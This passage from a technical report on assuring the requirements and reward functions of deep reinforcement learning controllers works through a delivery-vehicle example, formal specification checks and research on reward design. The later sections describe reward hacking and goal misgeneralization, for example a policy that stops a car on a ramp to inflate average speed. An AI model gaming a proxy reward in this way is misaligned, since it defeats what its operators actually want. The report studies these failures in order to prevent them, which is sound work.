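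Trying to prove the entailment can expose a missing requirement, such as one to protect the operators who recover a damaged delivery vehicle. To deduce the operators' safety from SR3, the collision limit, an engineer has to assume that only the obstacle can damage the vehicle. Once the engineer writes down this assumption, which SR3 does not state, a reviewer can see that it is doubtful.

Deduction can also show that a requirement has consequences nobody wanted. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives the example of an automatic handbrake that must release when the engine speed rises. Engine speed also rises when the air conditioner starts. Each statement looks harmless by itself, but together they imply that switching on the air conditioning releases the handbrake.

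Among domain assumptions, Van Lamsweerde separates natural laws, which always hold, from hypotheses that may not hold, such as "handbrakes are never used below temperatures of –50°". Other assumptions, called expectations, are about how people or other components will behave, for example that a driver who wants to start will press the accelerator. The machine cannot enforce an expectation, so somebody may have to write and teach a procedure.

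NASA has adopted the same reasoning for learned components. Neogi (2024), in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, asks engineers to check the component, the domain assumptions, and whether the two together have the required effect. Neogi also asks them to validate assumptions about the environment both at design time and in operation. This matters for a DRL controller because much of E is in the simulator's code, where reviewers may never see it stated in words. The delivery vehicle's simulator, for instance, contains one obstacle and eight zones, but SR1 to SR3 do not state that the real site does too.

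Jackson adds that E must describe the environment after the machine arrives, which may differ from the one engineers studied. If workers learn that a delivery vehicle always stops for them, they may start to walk in front of it. A simulator based on their old habits would then be wrong.

### Completeness relative to stated goals

A specification is complete relative to a set of stated goals if every goal follows from the specification and the domain assumptions. Engineers can prove such completeness or find a counterexample. Suppose the stated goal for the delivery vehicle is that the goods spend fewer than 20 time steps in total in unsafe zones. SR2, read as a limit on each stay, does not imply this goal, and the mission with three stays of 10 steps is a counterexample.

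Intent requires more, because the record has to be complete relative to what the stakeholders want. This can't be proved, because a proof needs both sides of the comparison in writing, and one side is a shared understanding in people's heads. If the stakeholders write down more of what they want, the record gets longer, but it may still leave something out. Meyer (2019), in *Are my requirements complete?*, accepts that nobody can be sure they have not forgotten something a person wanted or a property the environment imposes. One criterion in an IEEE standard is that "all requirements" be included, which he calls useless because it only repeats the question.

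Jackson gives a further reason. General statements about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions, so E is never finished either.

The proof is more reliable than the human review proposed for the battery monitor, but like that review, it misses needs that nobody listed. If the hazard study had overlooked the danger of accumulated exposure, no counterexample to SR2 would have appeared.

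A more modest aim may be enough in practice. *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, 2000) defines a specification as sufficiently complete if it distinguishes wanted implementations from unwanted ones with respect to the properties that designers and customers care about. For a safety-critical system, Leveson suggests taking those properties partly from a hazard analysis. The result depends on the quality of that analysis.

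### Two formulas for one sentence

Engineers translate the requirements into a formal language so that a computer can analyse them. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for stating how measured quantities must behave over time. Its operators include G ("always") and F ("at some point"), each of which applies over a specified time interval.

Let z be 1 at every time step that the delivery vehicle spends in an unsafe zone and 0 at every other step. A mission has at most 250 steps, numbered 0 to 249. If SR2 limits each stay, it becomes

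G[0,229] F[0,20] (z = 0)

From every step up to 229, the vehicle must be outside the zones at that step or within the next 20. No stay can therefore last 21 steps. If the requirement limits the total, the engineer needs a second signal, c, which counts the zone steps so far, because standard STL has no operator that adds up time. The formula that matches the hazard study is

G[0,249] (c < 20)

The two formulas give different results for a vehicle that is inside zones during steps 11–20, 51–60 and 91–100. Its longest stay is 10 steps, so it satisfies the limit on each stay. Its running total reaches 20 at step 60 and ends at 30, so it violates the limit on the total. STL also gives a margin, called robustness, which is –10 for the second formula because the total exceeds the threshold by 10.

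An STL formula is evaluated on one run at a time. SR1 and SR3 concern the share of missions that go well or badly, so the engineer has to express them using the probability that a formula holds. SR3, as intended, limits the probability of F[0,249] (collision) to 0.1. The testers reported an average for SR2, which corresponds to neither of SR2's formulas because an average is a property of many missions.

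Whoever writes the formula has to choose a reading, but logical analysis cannot show which reading the stakeholders meant. The stakeholders have to decide that, either from the formula or from example runs such as the one above. Experiments are needed to determine how well people can read formulas.

### Consistency

A set of requirements is consistent if at least one possible behaviour satisfies all of them. Suppose someone adds a requirement that the delivery vehicle spend 25 steps at a charging point on every mission, and the site plan puts the charging point inside an unsafe zone. Any mission that meets the new requirement then breaks the limit of fewer than 20 zone steps. The two requirements contradict each other only if the site plan is among the domain assumptions.

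Consistency is a weak property. One lucky run is enough to establish it, even if the requirements conflict in almost every other situation.

### Realizability

Requirements are realizable if some controller can meet them whatever the environment does. Suppose the vehicle must always reach its destination and never enter an unsafe zone. These requirements are consistent, since many layouts leave a clear path. But the simulator places zones at random, and if they can surround the destination, no controller can meet both requirements in every layout.

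The stakeholders can then allow some missions to fail, as SR1 does, or allow short stays in the zones. They can also add a domain assumption that a clear path always exists, but then somebody at the site has to keep one clear. Each option settles a question about the desired behaviour that the original sentences left open.

Reinforcement learning can hide this problem because training on impossible requirements still produces a policy. The reward function determines which requirement that policy breaks. In the trials where the vehicle ran out of energy, for example, the policy could have been weak, or the layout could have been impossible for any policy to solve within 250 steps.

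A controller may also lack the information it needs to meet a requirement. Jackson imagines a lift customer who wants a request cancelled if the passenger who made it gets out early. No machine can do this with conventional lift equipment, because the equipment cannot detect which passenger pressed the button. Similarly, the delivery vehicle's policy chooses wheel speeds from 48 current range readings, none of which records how long the goods have spent in unsafe zones. The vehicle can meet the limit on total time in these zones by staying out of them, but it cannot become more cautious after 15 steps inside them. A requirement to do so would be unrealizable until the developers added a counter of zone steps to the state.

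### Vacuity

A requirement passes vacuously if it holds only because its trigger never occurs. Suppose the delivery vehicle has to stop whenever a person is within two metres, but the simulator contains no people. Every policy then meets the requirement in every trial.

An engineer can detect this by replacing the required response with its opposite and running the check again. If "accelerate when a person is within two metres" also passes, the trials have provided no evidence about how the controller behaves near people. The fault may be in the requirement if people never enter the site, or in the simulator if they do, and only somebody who knows the site can say which.

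### Coverage by mutation

A set of requirements can pass all these checks and still permit terrible behaviour. The University of Cambridge's *Is a formal specification complete?* describes a designer who keeps adding assertions to rule out behaviour known to be wrong and needs to know when to stop. Mutation roughly measures how complete the requirements are. The engineer alters the system's behaviour and checks whether the altered version violates any requirement. If it does not, the requirements do not distinguish the two versions.

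| Alteration to the delivery vehicle | Requirement violated |
|---|---|
| Drives towards the obstacle on every mission | SR3 |
| Waits inside a zone for 30 steps | SR2 |
| Drives in reverse throughout | None |
| Makes three stays of 10 steps in zones | None, if SR2 limits each stay |
| Arrives with one unit of energy left after a long detour | None |

A program can generate hundreds of such alterations by reversing a wheel speed, delaying an action or freezing a sensor. People then have to judge whether each alteration that violates no requirement reveals a gap. Allowing the controller to drive in reverse may be a gap, while allowing a long detour may not matter. A perfect score would be undesirable, because ruling out every alteration would leave the training program no freedom to find a better way of driving.

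Unlike the other checks, mutation can reveal a need that nobody has written down, but only if one of the alterations happens to violate that need and a reviewer recognises the violation.

### A response for every circumstance

Analysts can also look for missing requirements by using general knowledge of how control systems fail. In the mid-1980s Matthew Jaffe, Nancy Leveson and their colleagues began collecting rules about what any specification for process-control software has to cover. They published 26 formal criteria in 1991, and by 2000 Leveson had extended the list to about 60.

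Jaffe and Leveson (1989), in *Completeness, Robustness, and Safety in Real-Time Software Requirements Specification*, treat each requirement as a trigger and an output. If one requirement covers an input above 5, another has to cover an input of 5 or less, and a third the case where no input arrives. More generally, the triggers joined by "or" must form a tautology, a statement that is always true. Two requirements can meet this test if their triggers are vague enough, so Jaffe and Leveson also list what triggers need to mention, including ranges of values, times, startup and overload.

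Many of the criteria come with an accident or failure, and engineers can turn them into questions about a learned controller:

| What needs a specified response | A failure that Jaffe and Leveson cite | Question for the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Values outside the expected range | A computer suppressed extreme ozone readings as errors, so the hole over the South Pole went undetected for six years | What should it do with a range reading that no real object could produce? |
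| Startup after an interruption | A computer resumed an old count of pump revolutions and overfilled a chemical reactor | What if it restarts in mid-mission, or begins inside an unsafe zone? |
| Old data or commands | A bomber's weapons bay door closed hours after someone had pressed the switch | How long may it steer by the last reading from a silent sensor? |
| An expected effect that does not occur | A furnace burned out on full power while a broken thermometer registered zero | What if the wheels turn but the destination gets no closer? |

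SR1 to SR3 answer none of these questions. The omission is easy to miss with a trained network, because the network produces wheel speeds for any 48 numbers, including 48 zeros from dead sensors. If an assessor applied the criterion to the policy, the policy would pass at once, so the assessor has to apply it to the requirements and check whether anyone decided what the response should be.

The criteria also apply to guards that hand control to a backup. Jaffe and Leveson observe that a system that leaves its normal mode because of overload needs a rule for returning to it, with a delay, or it may switch back and forth. The specification for a guarded DRL controller must likewise state when, if ever, the learned controller may take over again. Leveson reports that most accidents happen during startup, shutdown or a change of mode. A policy may have little training in these situations if every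 simulated run begins in normal operation.

Some criteria reveal that whole functions are missing. If software has to warn an air traffic controller that an aircraft is too low, it probably also has to report when the aircraft is back at a safe altitude. But Jaffe and Leveson claim only "internal" completeness, which means that the questions raised by the specification's contents can be answered from the specification itself. Nothing in the specification can settle whether an autopilot should control the throttle at all.

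Engineers have used the criteria as checklists for radar systems and for the Japanese module of Space Station Freedom, and medical-device inspectors at the US Food and Drug Administration have used them as review criteria. Leveson writes that trials on American and Japanese spacecraft systems supported the criteria's usefulness, but does not say how many faults they found. She reports that industrial users found the criteria very useful but hard to apply as a checklist, so she built many of them into a specification language.

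### What engineers found by formalising requirements

The aircraft equipment company Rockwell Collins tried formal analysis on a flight guidance system, which tells the pilot and autopilot how to pitch and roll the aircraft. *Proving the Shalls* (Miller, Tribble and Heimdahl, 2003) describes the work. The team began with 281 requirements, written as ordinary English sentences containing the word "shall". The engineers then wrote a formal model of the logic that selects the operating modes. The model was about 160 pages long, with 41 input variables and 16 small state machines. They also translated all the requirements into formulas and compared them with the model.

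For this they used a model checker, a program that examines every state a model can reach and produces a counterexample when a formula fails. Checking the whole set took less than an hour. The counterexamples revealed several errors in the model that simulation had not found.

The finding most relevant to Intent came earlier, when the engineers kept going back to change the English requirements as they built the model. Miller and colleagues write that sometimes these requirements "were just wrong", though more often they needed reorganising. A later journal version by Miller, Tribble and colleagues reports numerous errors in both the original requirements and the model. Neither account separates wrong requirements from missing ones.

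The method compares two descriptions of the same system. It is good at finding errors because a disagreement proves that at least one description is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since a team that misunderstands what pilots need can make the same mistake in both.

A second Rockwell Collins project, for the US Air Force, compared model checking with testing. According to Rockwell Collins' *Lessons from Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* (2012), separate teams examined the logic that manages redundant components in an uncrewed aircraft's flight control system. The model-checking team checked 62 properties and found 12 errors with 40% of the total effort, while the testing team used the other 60% and found none. This is impressive evidence for model checking, but it mainly concerns Correctness. In a 2010 article on three industrial case studies, Miller, Whalen and Cofer write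 that model checking is more likely than testing to find design errors because the tools examine all combinations of inputs and states.

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) reduces how much logic engineers need to write. They enter requirements in a restricted form of English called FRETISH, and the tool translates them into formulas. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) reviews four case studies and concludes that the tool is suitable for both eliciting requirements and tracing them into formal specifications.

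*FRETting about Requirements* (2021) describes one such project, on an aircraft engine controller. The requirements became more detailed and less ambiguous, and much of the added detail came from discussions with the industrial partner rather than from the existing documents. The partner said that the tool "forces you to think about the actual meaning" of the English. This suggests that formalising can help with missing requirements. Translating the English raises questions that the documents don't answer, and a stakeholder who is asked them may describe needs that were never recorded. The benefit therefore depends on having someone to ask.

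*Plenty to FRET About* (2026) uses a hazard analysis to derive formal requirements for a robot that helps people to dress. The realizability check found faults of another kind in these requirements, some of which conflicted with each other. It also reported three errors in the requirements on the team's capabilities and authority, all related to an underspecified initial state. Similar errors appeared in the requirements on control and coordination and in those on communication. The startup criterion that Jaffe and Leveson proposed decades earlier covers the same omission. Several checks timed out, so the assessor has no result for those groups of requirements.

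The aircraft projects concerned conventional control logic, so they offer only indirect evidence about DRL controllers. The requirements could be checked before training, since this doesn't need a policy. Checking the trained policy is harder. The delivery vehicle's policy has 48 numerical inputs, and even in the flight guidance model, a few integer inputs such as altitude created too many states, so the engineers had to replace comparisons of numbers with true-or-false inputs.

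Logical analysis also depends on whether anyone can write the formulas. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, calls a specification "actionable" if it states precisely what the system must do, so that engineers can also deduce what it must not do. Engineers can write such a specification for collision avoidance, because they know how to build it conventionally, and for staying inside a geofence. They cannot write one for a bird classifier, because nobody can define a hummingbird in a formula. An actionable specification is easier to write for a DRL controller that works from distances and speeds than for one that works from camera images. Goodloe notes that even when engineers cannot write one for the learned component, they can sometimes write one for other parts of the system that keep it safe.

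### Refining and generating specifications automatically

Recent research gives some of the writing to a program. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, which changes a specification when a controller fails to learn from it. The user states a task as regions to reach and regions to avoid. The system converts this into a reward function and trains a policy for each leg of the route. If the policy for a leg succeeds less often than a chosen threshold, AutoSpec examines sample runs and tries four changes in order:

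- It shrinks the target to the part that the policy managed to reach, and adds places where runs became unsafe to the region to avoid.
- It inserts a waypoint.
- It removes starting points from which the policy failed.
- It adds an alternative route.

In one example, a robot has to pass through a middle region of a nine-room building on the way to its goal. The robot cannot recover if it enters one part of that region, so AutoSpec redraws the region to exclude that part. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that the four changes AutoSpec can make are all sound, meaning any run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one. If none of the four raises the success rate above the threshold, AutoSpec leaves that leg of the specification unchanged.

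AutoSpec's refinements are sound relative to the original specification, so they preserve a requirement that wrongly forbids something. AutoSpec is also unlikely to repair a requirement that permits too much, because it acts only when learning fails. A policy might easily learn to keep each stay in an unsafe zone under 21 steps, and AutoSpec would then leave SR2 unchanged. Its refinements could still help someone assess Intent. The user had not recorded the trap in the middle region, and a reviewer could ask whether it exists in the real building and whether people need the robot to go there.

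*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write specifications for finished programs. A proof that the program satisfies the specification is not enough, because a specification that permits everything passes too. SpecRL therefore uses a form of mutation, in which it runs the program, changes the output to a wrong value, and scores the specification by the share of wrong outputs it rejects.

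A program that returns the largest number in a list should return 5 for the input 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. A specification for it can be tested against four wrong results: 14, 100 and 3 for that input, and a wrong answer for an empty list. A specification that covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every element rejects only the 3. If it also requires the result to be a member of the list, it rejects 14 and 100 as well, but it still allows any result for an empty list. On a benchmark unlike the training data, a model with 7 billion parameters trained in this way showed relative improvements over ordinary fine-tuning of about 50% in verification success and 26% in completeness.

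Huang and colleagues state that this completeness is relative to the program and does not cover intentions that are absent from the code. Every altered output counts as wrong because the program's own output counts as right. If the program contains a mistake, a specification with a perfect score will include the mistake as a requirement. The same would happen with a trained policy. A specification generated from the delivery vehicle's behaviour might permit a total of 30 steps in unsafe zones, and the problem would be found only if someone who knew about the goods read the specification and objected.

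## Whether the reward function agrees with the requirements

Training does not use the requirements directly. A good requirement influences the controller only to the extent that the reward function, or a constraint added to it, penalises violations. An assessor who has accepted the requirements therefore still needs evidence that the reward function agrees with them.

A sign error can make the reward function contradict the requirements. Imrie and colleagues print the delivery vehicle's reward as progress minus a cost, but give the costs as negative numbers, so the printed formula rewards the vehicle for colliding. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the text describes a penalty and the trained vehicle mostly avoided the obstacle. But if the code had contained the same error, a review of SR1 to SR3 would not have caught it.

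Even a reward function without mistakes usually differs in form from a safety requirement. The requirement "fewer than 20 steps in unsafe zones" is a limit. If the reward function only subtracts a penalty for each such step, the best policy will break that limit whenever doing so adds more reward than the penalties remove.

### One limit, two layouts

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Reaching the destination earns 100, each step in an unsafe zone costs w, and there is no discounting. A direct route crosses the zones and succeeds with probability 0.9. A detour avoids them but succeeds with probability 0.7, because the vehicle more often runs out of energy. If the direct route always involves n unsafe steps, the expected totals are

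direct route: 90 − nw

detour: 70

The best policy takes the direct route when nw is less than 20. The stakeholders want it to take 19 unsafe steps where that improves the chance of delivery, but never 20. So 19w must be less than 20 and 20w must be greater than 20, which puts w between 1 and about 1.05.

In another layout the detour succeeds with probability 0.8. The direct route gains only 10, and the same calculation puts w between 0.5 and about 0.53. The ranges do not overlap, so no single weight expresses the limit in both layouts.

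| Weight w | Most unsafe steps taken, detour succeeds with 0.7 | Most unsafe steps taken, detour succeeds with 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 39 | 19 |
| 1.02 | 19 | 9 |
| 5.1 | 3 | 1 |

A high weight protects the goods but can reduce deliveries, which the stakeholders also want. Above 5, the penalty for twenty unsafe steps exceeds the reward for a delivery, so the best policy observes the limit in every layout. But with a weight of 5.1, the best policy also gives up a direct route with only four unsafe steps. If the detour succeeds with probability 0.7, the policy then fails on 30% of missions instead of 10%.

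A large one-off penalty on the twentieth unsafe step would work better. The state would have to include a count of unsafe steps, because a standard reward function depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Ashton (2020), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL*, finds the same problem with legal rules, many of which restrict sequences of actions. A designer can express such a rule in terms of states by adding a variable that records whether the forbidden sequence has occurred, but doing this for many rules makes the state large and training inefficient.

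If exposure varies from run to run, the gain from taking the direct route can again outweigh the one-off penalty. With a penalty of 200, the best policy takes the direct route as long as the share of missions reaching the twentieth step is below 10% in one layout and 5% in the other, and nobody chose these thresholds.

### Taking the limit out of the reward

In a constrained formulation, the engineer gives the training program a reward to maximise and, separately, one or more costs with upper limits. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) describes several forms of limit. If the program could enforce a limit of 19 unsafe steps on every mission, then in both layouts it would allow the direct route when it has 19 unsafe steps and rule it out when it has 20, and nobody would have to choose w.

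Often, however, the limit applies to the expected cost, which is an average over missions. Suppose the direct route takes 25 unsafe steps and the detour succeeds with probability 0.7. A policy that randomly takes the direct route on 76% of missions and the detour on the rest averages exactly 19 unsafe steps, and its success rate is about 85% instead of 70%. This is the best mix of the two routes under the average limit, but it breaks the intended limit on 76% of missions.

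| What the limit applies to | What it leaves open for a single mission |
|---|---|
| Expected total | Any amount of exposure, if other missions have less |
| Expected discounted total | The same, and late exposure counts for less: with γ at 0.99, 20 steps that begin at step 100 count as about 6.7 |
| Probability that the total exceeds 19 | How far the exceptional missions go over the limit |
| A running count, at every step | Nothing, if the count is accurate and the controller can always comply |

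Choosing a row of this table settles questions about the requirements, such as the ambiguity in SR2, so the stakeholders should see the choice. It also affects exposure across sites. If the program averages over all layouts, low exposure in easy layouts can offset high exposure in hard ones.

Whichever form the engineer chooses, the constraint is a goal for training. The training program estimates the constrained quantity from simulated runs and may stop before finding a policy that complies, so someone still has to test the finished controller against the limit.

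### Tasks that no reward can express

The weight example fixes the form of the reward, so it leaves open whether a better-designed reward could express any requirement. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied this question for Markov rewards, the standard kind, which ignore history. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of runs, and prove that under each definition some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward that captures them.

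One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this. Any reward that makes both policies optimal makes both actions optimal in both states, so repeating one action everywhere is also optimal, although the task forbids it. For a similar reason, a reward can't express the task "always move in the same direction", where any direction will do. A requirement that vehicles always pass each other on the same side, whichever side that is, would have this structure.

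*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains an example in which two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches. No reward can rank one above the other, which is harmless if the state really is unreachable. But if it is unreachable only in the simulator, the controller may reach it in service, and the reward cannot specify which behaviour is preferred there.

The result closest to the weight example is that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them. Abel and colleagues conclude that the designer has to know precisely which environment the controller will operate in. For an assessor, this means that evidence about a reward function covers only the environments in which somebody checked it, and that the function has to be checked again for a new site.

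For a finite environment, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a suitable reward exists and, if so, construct it. Abel and colleagues ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 per setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no suitable reward, so the problem also occurs outside contrived examples.

These theorems assume finite environments, deterministic policies and rewards, and a fixed discount factor, and they do not cover how learning proceeds. Some tasks remain inexpressible even if the designer can also choose the discount factor. A controller with 48 continuous sensor readings is outside these assumptions, so its developers cannot simply run the algorithm. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds that Abel and colleagues give counterexamples rather than necessary and sufficient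 conditions, so an engineer cannot use their theorems to determine whether a particular requirement is expressible.

Some researchers replace the hand-written reward with a formula in temporal logic, the family of languages to which STL belongs. A program can turn the formula into a reward by adding to the state a record of how much of the formula the run has fulfilled, which generalises the counter of unsafe steps. More tasks can be expressed this way, but some of them cannot be learned reliably. Suppose the formula requires that a failure never occurs, and that one of two actions has a small probability p of causing the failure at each step while the other has none. However long training lasts, p could be so small that neither action has yet failed, and the learning algorithm then cannot distinguish them. Over unlimited time, the wrong choice leads to failure with probability 1. A guarantee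 therefore needs a further assumption, such as a known minimum for p, or a time limit. On a mission of 250 steps, the risk is at most 250p, which is negligible when p is tiny. Because the risk depends on the length of the mission, a requirement for a learned controller should state the period it covers.

### When a higher score cannot mean worse behaviour

If no reward matches the requirements exactly, an approximate one might still be safe to maximise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls the approximate reward the proxy, and uses "true reward" for the one people care about. The pair is hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders. Otherwise, no increase in the proxy can lower the true reward.

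Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it alone, the proxy and the owner's reward are an unhackable pair. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse.

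The safe pair becomes hackable if the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, then earns more from the proxy than cleaning only the kitchen (0.5 against 0), although its true value is lower (0.5 against 1). Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over all policies that may act at random, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The same holds for just the policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy. Non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist for a finite set of policies, but training searches a continuous range of network weights.

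An assurance argument therefore cannot rely on the general inference that a policy with more reward is safer because the reward approximates the requirements. It needs evidence about the particular policy. Skalse and colleagues similarly recommend using learned rewards to obtain a policy in a safe and controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment.

The theorem covers finite environments and Markov rewards. Its definition counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if they disagree only about strange policies that training would never find, so a hackable pair will not necessarily lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition "clearly too restrictive" and proposes another, in which the proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference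 policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the rewards it repairs do not lead to hacking in this weaker sense.

When a DRL controller replaces a conventional one, the conventional controller is a natural reference policy. A proof that the new controller does at least as well would be useful, but it would cover only average performance, which could improve even if the new controller caused a rare catastrophe that the old one never caused.

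### What stronger training does to a faulty reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) measured how often reward hacking occurs. They built nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and flying a plane in a video game. They trained policies on the faulty rewards, then scored the policies with the rewards they treated as true. They also varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

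In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell suddenly. In one traffic case, the reward was based on average speed instead of journey time. Small networks merged their car onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed but left its passengers stuck.

The nine rewards are faulty in ways that resemble specification gaps. Four contain the right needs with the wrong weights, and the true reward fell with one of them. Another four replace, omit or add a need, and the true reward fell with three of them. The last measures speed on only part of the road, and the true reward fell with it too. Nine cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that a missing need does more harm than a badly weighted one. The count may understate the harm from wrong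 weights, because one of the three apparently harmless misweighted rewards, in the video game, reduced the true reward when Pan and colleagues trained for longer.

Reward hacking occurred even though the faulty and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases. A developer who checks a few runs and finds that reward rises with good behaviour therefore learns little about what further training will do. Tests on a small prototype also do not carry over to a larger network with the same reward. Pan and colleagues also tried three automatic detectors that compare a new policy with a trusted one. The detectors scored between 45% and 89%, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. Each scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks.

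In the insulin case, whether the reward function is faulty depends on the choice of true reward. The function measured medical risk, and larger networks did reduce that risk. They also used more insulin, and with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, the treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they judged it for a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but a doctor might count it as a success. Researchers who experiment on reward functions take the true reward as given, whereas an assessor of Intent has to establish whose needs it represents.

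### A sound reward and the wrong goal

A policy can also learn something unwanted from a correct reward function. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained policies on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The policy receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the policy still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

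In another game, the policy earned its reward by opening chests with keys. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the policy usually collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although spare keys were worthless.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the policy to find it anywhere. But in a maze game, Langosco and colleagues found that policies kept heading for the usual corner until the region of possible goal positions was quite large, so a developer cannot know in advance how much variety a new task needs.

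If the requirement is to collect the coin wherever it is, then these policies lack Correctness and the requirement is fine. The experiments can also expose an ambiguity in the requirement. Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether people wanted yellow things or lines, which no one had to decide during training because the target was always a yellow line. An assessor can look for such cases without a trained policy by listing the features that always occur together in the simulator and asking the stakeholders which matter.

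### How experts write rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines reward functions from 19 publications on self-driving cars and proposes eight checks. The most useful ones for an assessor need only arithmetic. The assessor describes two drives, one of which any sensible person would prefer, and calculates which gets more reward. The paper compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine reward functions described in enough detail for this calculation, seven gave the car that crashed a higher score.

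A reward function can easily rank behaviour that violates a safety requirement above behaviour that meets it. Suppose a car receives a reward of 1 for each kilometre driven and −10 for a collision. A car that crashes after 50 kilometres receives a total of 40, while a parked car receives 0.

A related check finds the collision rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same. In this example it is one collision every 10 kilometres. If the stakeholders would rather leave the car parked than accept more than one collision per million kilometres, the penalty has to be a million. An assessor can thus compare a reward directly with a requirement that states a rate. None of the nine published rewards demanded safer driving than a rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Even the strictest would have favoured driving over parking for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often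 as that. (One of the nine was for a racing game, to which the standard does not apply.)

In practice, a very high penalty may teach a policy early in training never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. An assessor then needs to compare the final value with the requirements.

At least 13 of the 19 publications also used reward shaping, which rewards behaviour that usually helps, such as staying in the centre of the lane, as well as results. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a driver from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Shaping is safe if a proof shows that it leaves the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely came with such a proof.

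All eight research teams that described their design process had used trial and error. They trained a policy, watched it, adjusted the reward and tried again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning do this for an hour each. The task was a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and the aim was to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. Participants chose only four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

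More than half of the participants (53%) submitted a reward function whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the reward functions were valid, but with food and water in opposite corners only 47% were. One participant's function gave such a high reward for being hungry but not thirsty that the best policy was to drink forever. Most participants (83%) had rated how good each situation was in itself, without considering how rewards add up over time.

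Participants also tended to fit the reward to the training algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. In separate computer experiments on 5,196 reward functions, Booth and colleagues found that the rankings of the rewards under different discount factors were almost unrelated. A developer who changes the algorithm or its settings after reviewing a reward should therefore repeat the review.

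The participants were mostly students working on a toy task, so these percentages are not an estimate of the error rate of an aerospace team with weeks to work and colleagues to check the result. But the reward function for a real controller has far more than four numbers to set, and there is usually no agreed measure of success to test them against.

### Reward checking since 2025

More recent work offers tools for catching such mistakes. The alignment metric in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* relies on a stakeholder's preferences, so it does not need a true reward. In a study of 11 practitioners, those who had the metric chose significantly better reward functions. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) found that the metric also helps people tune a reward by hand, although participants still went through 40 rounds of changes.

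The metric needs many human judgements to predict how a trained policy will behave. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested it on a racing game with 400 recorded preferences. The metric needed about 100 of them to be clearly better than guessing at predicting which trained policies people would prefer. The project's own design runs collected 10 per round for at most four rounds, too few for the metric to help much. An applicant's report of good agreement with a dozen stakeholder rankings is therefore weak evidence.

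Language models now write reward functions too. Eureka, an early system described in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), uses GPT-4 to write rewards for robot control as code. It trains policies in simulation on hundreds of candidate rewards and develops the best candidates further. The paper studies how such rewards become misspecified and offers a diagnostic procedure that flags the faults while the language model refines its code.

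*GRACE* (2025) points out that Eureka assumes access to a true reward for judging its candidates. Intent then depends on that true reward. If it is a success rate that omits some need, the search will favour candidates that omit it as well. A reviewer can read generated code term by term and ask which requirement each term serves, though nobody will do this for hundreds of candidates. The arithmetic checks of Knox and colleagues are easier to automate. For each requirement, an engineer can write a pair of runs that differ only in whether they meet it, and reject any candidate that scores the violation higher.

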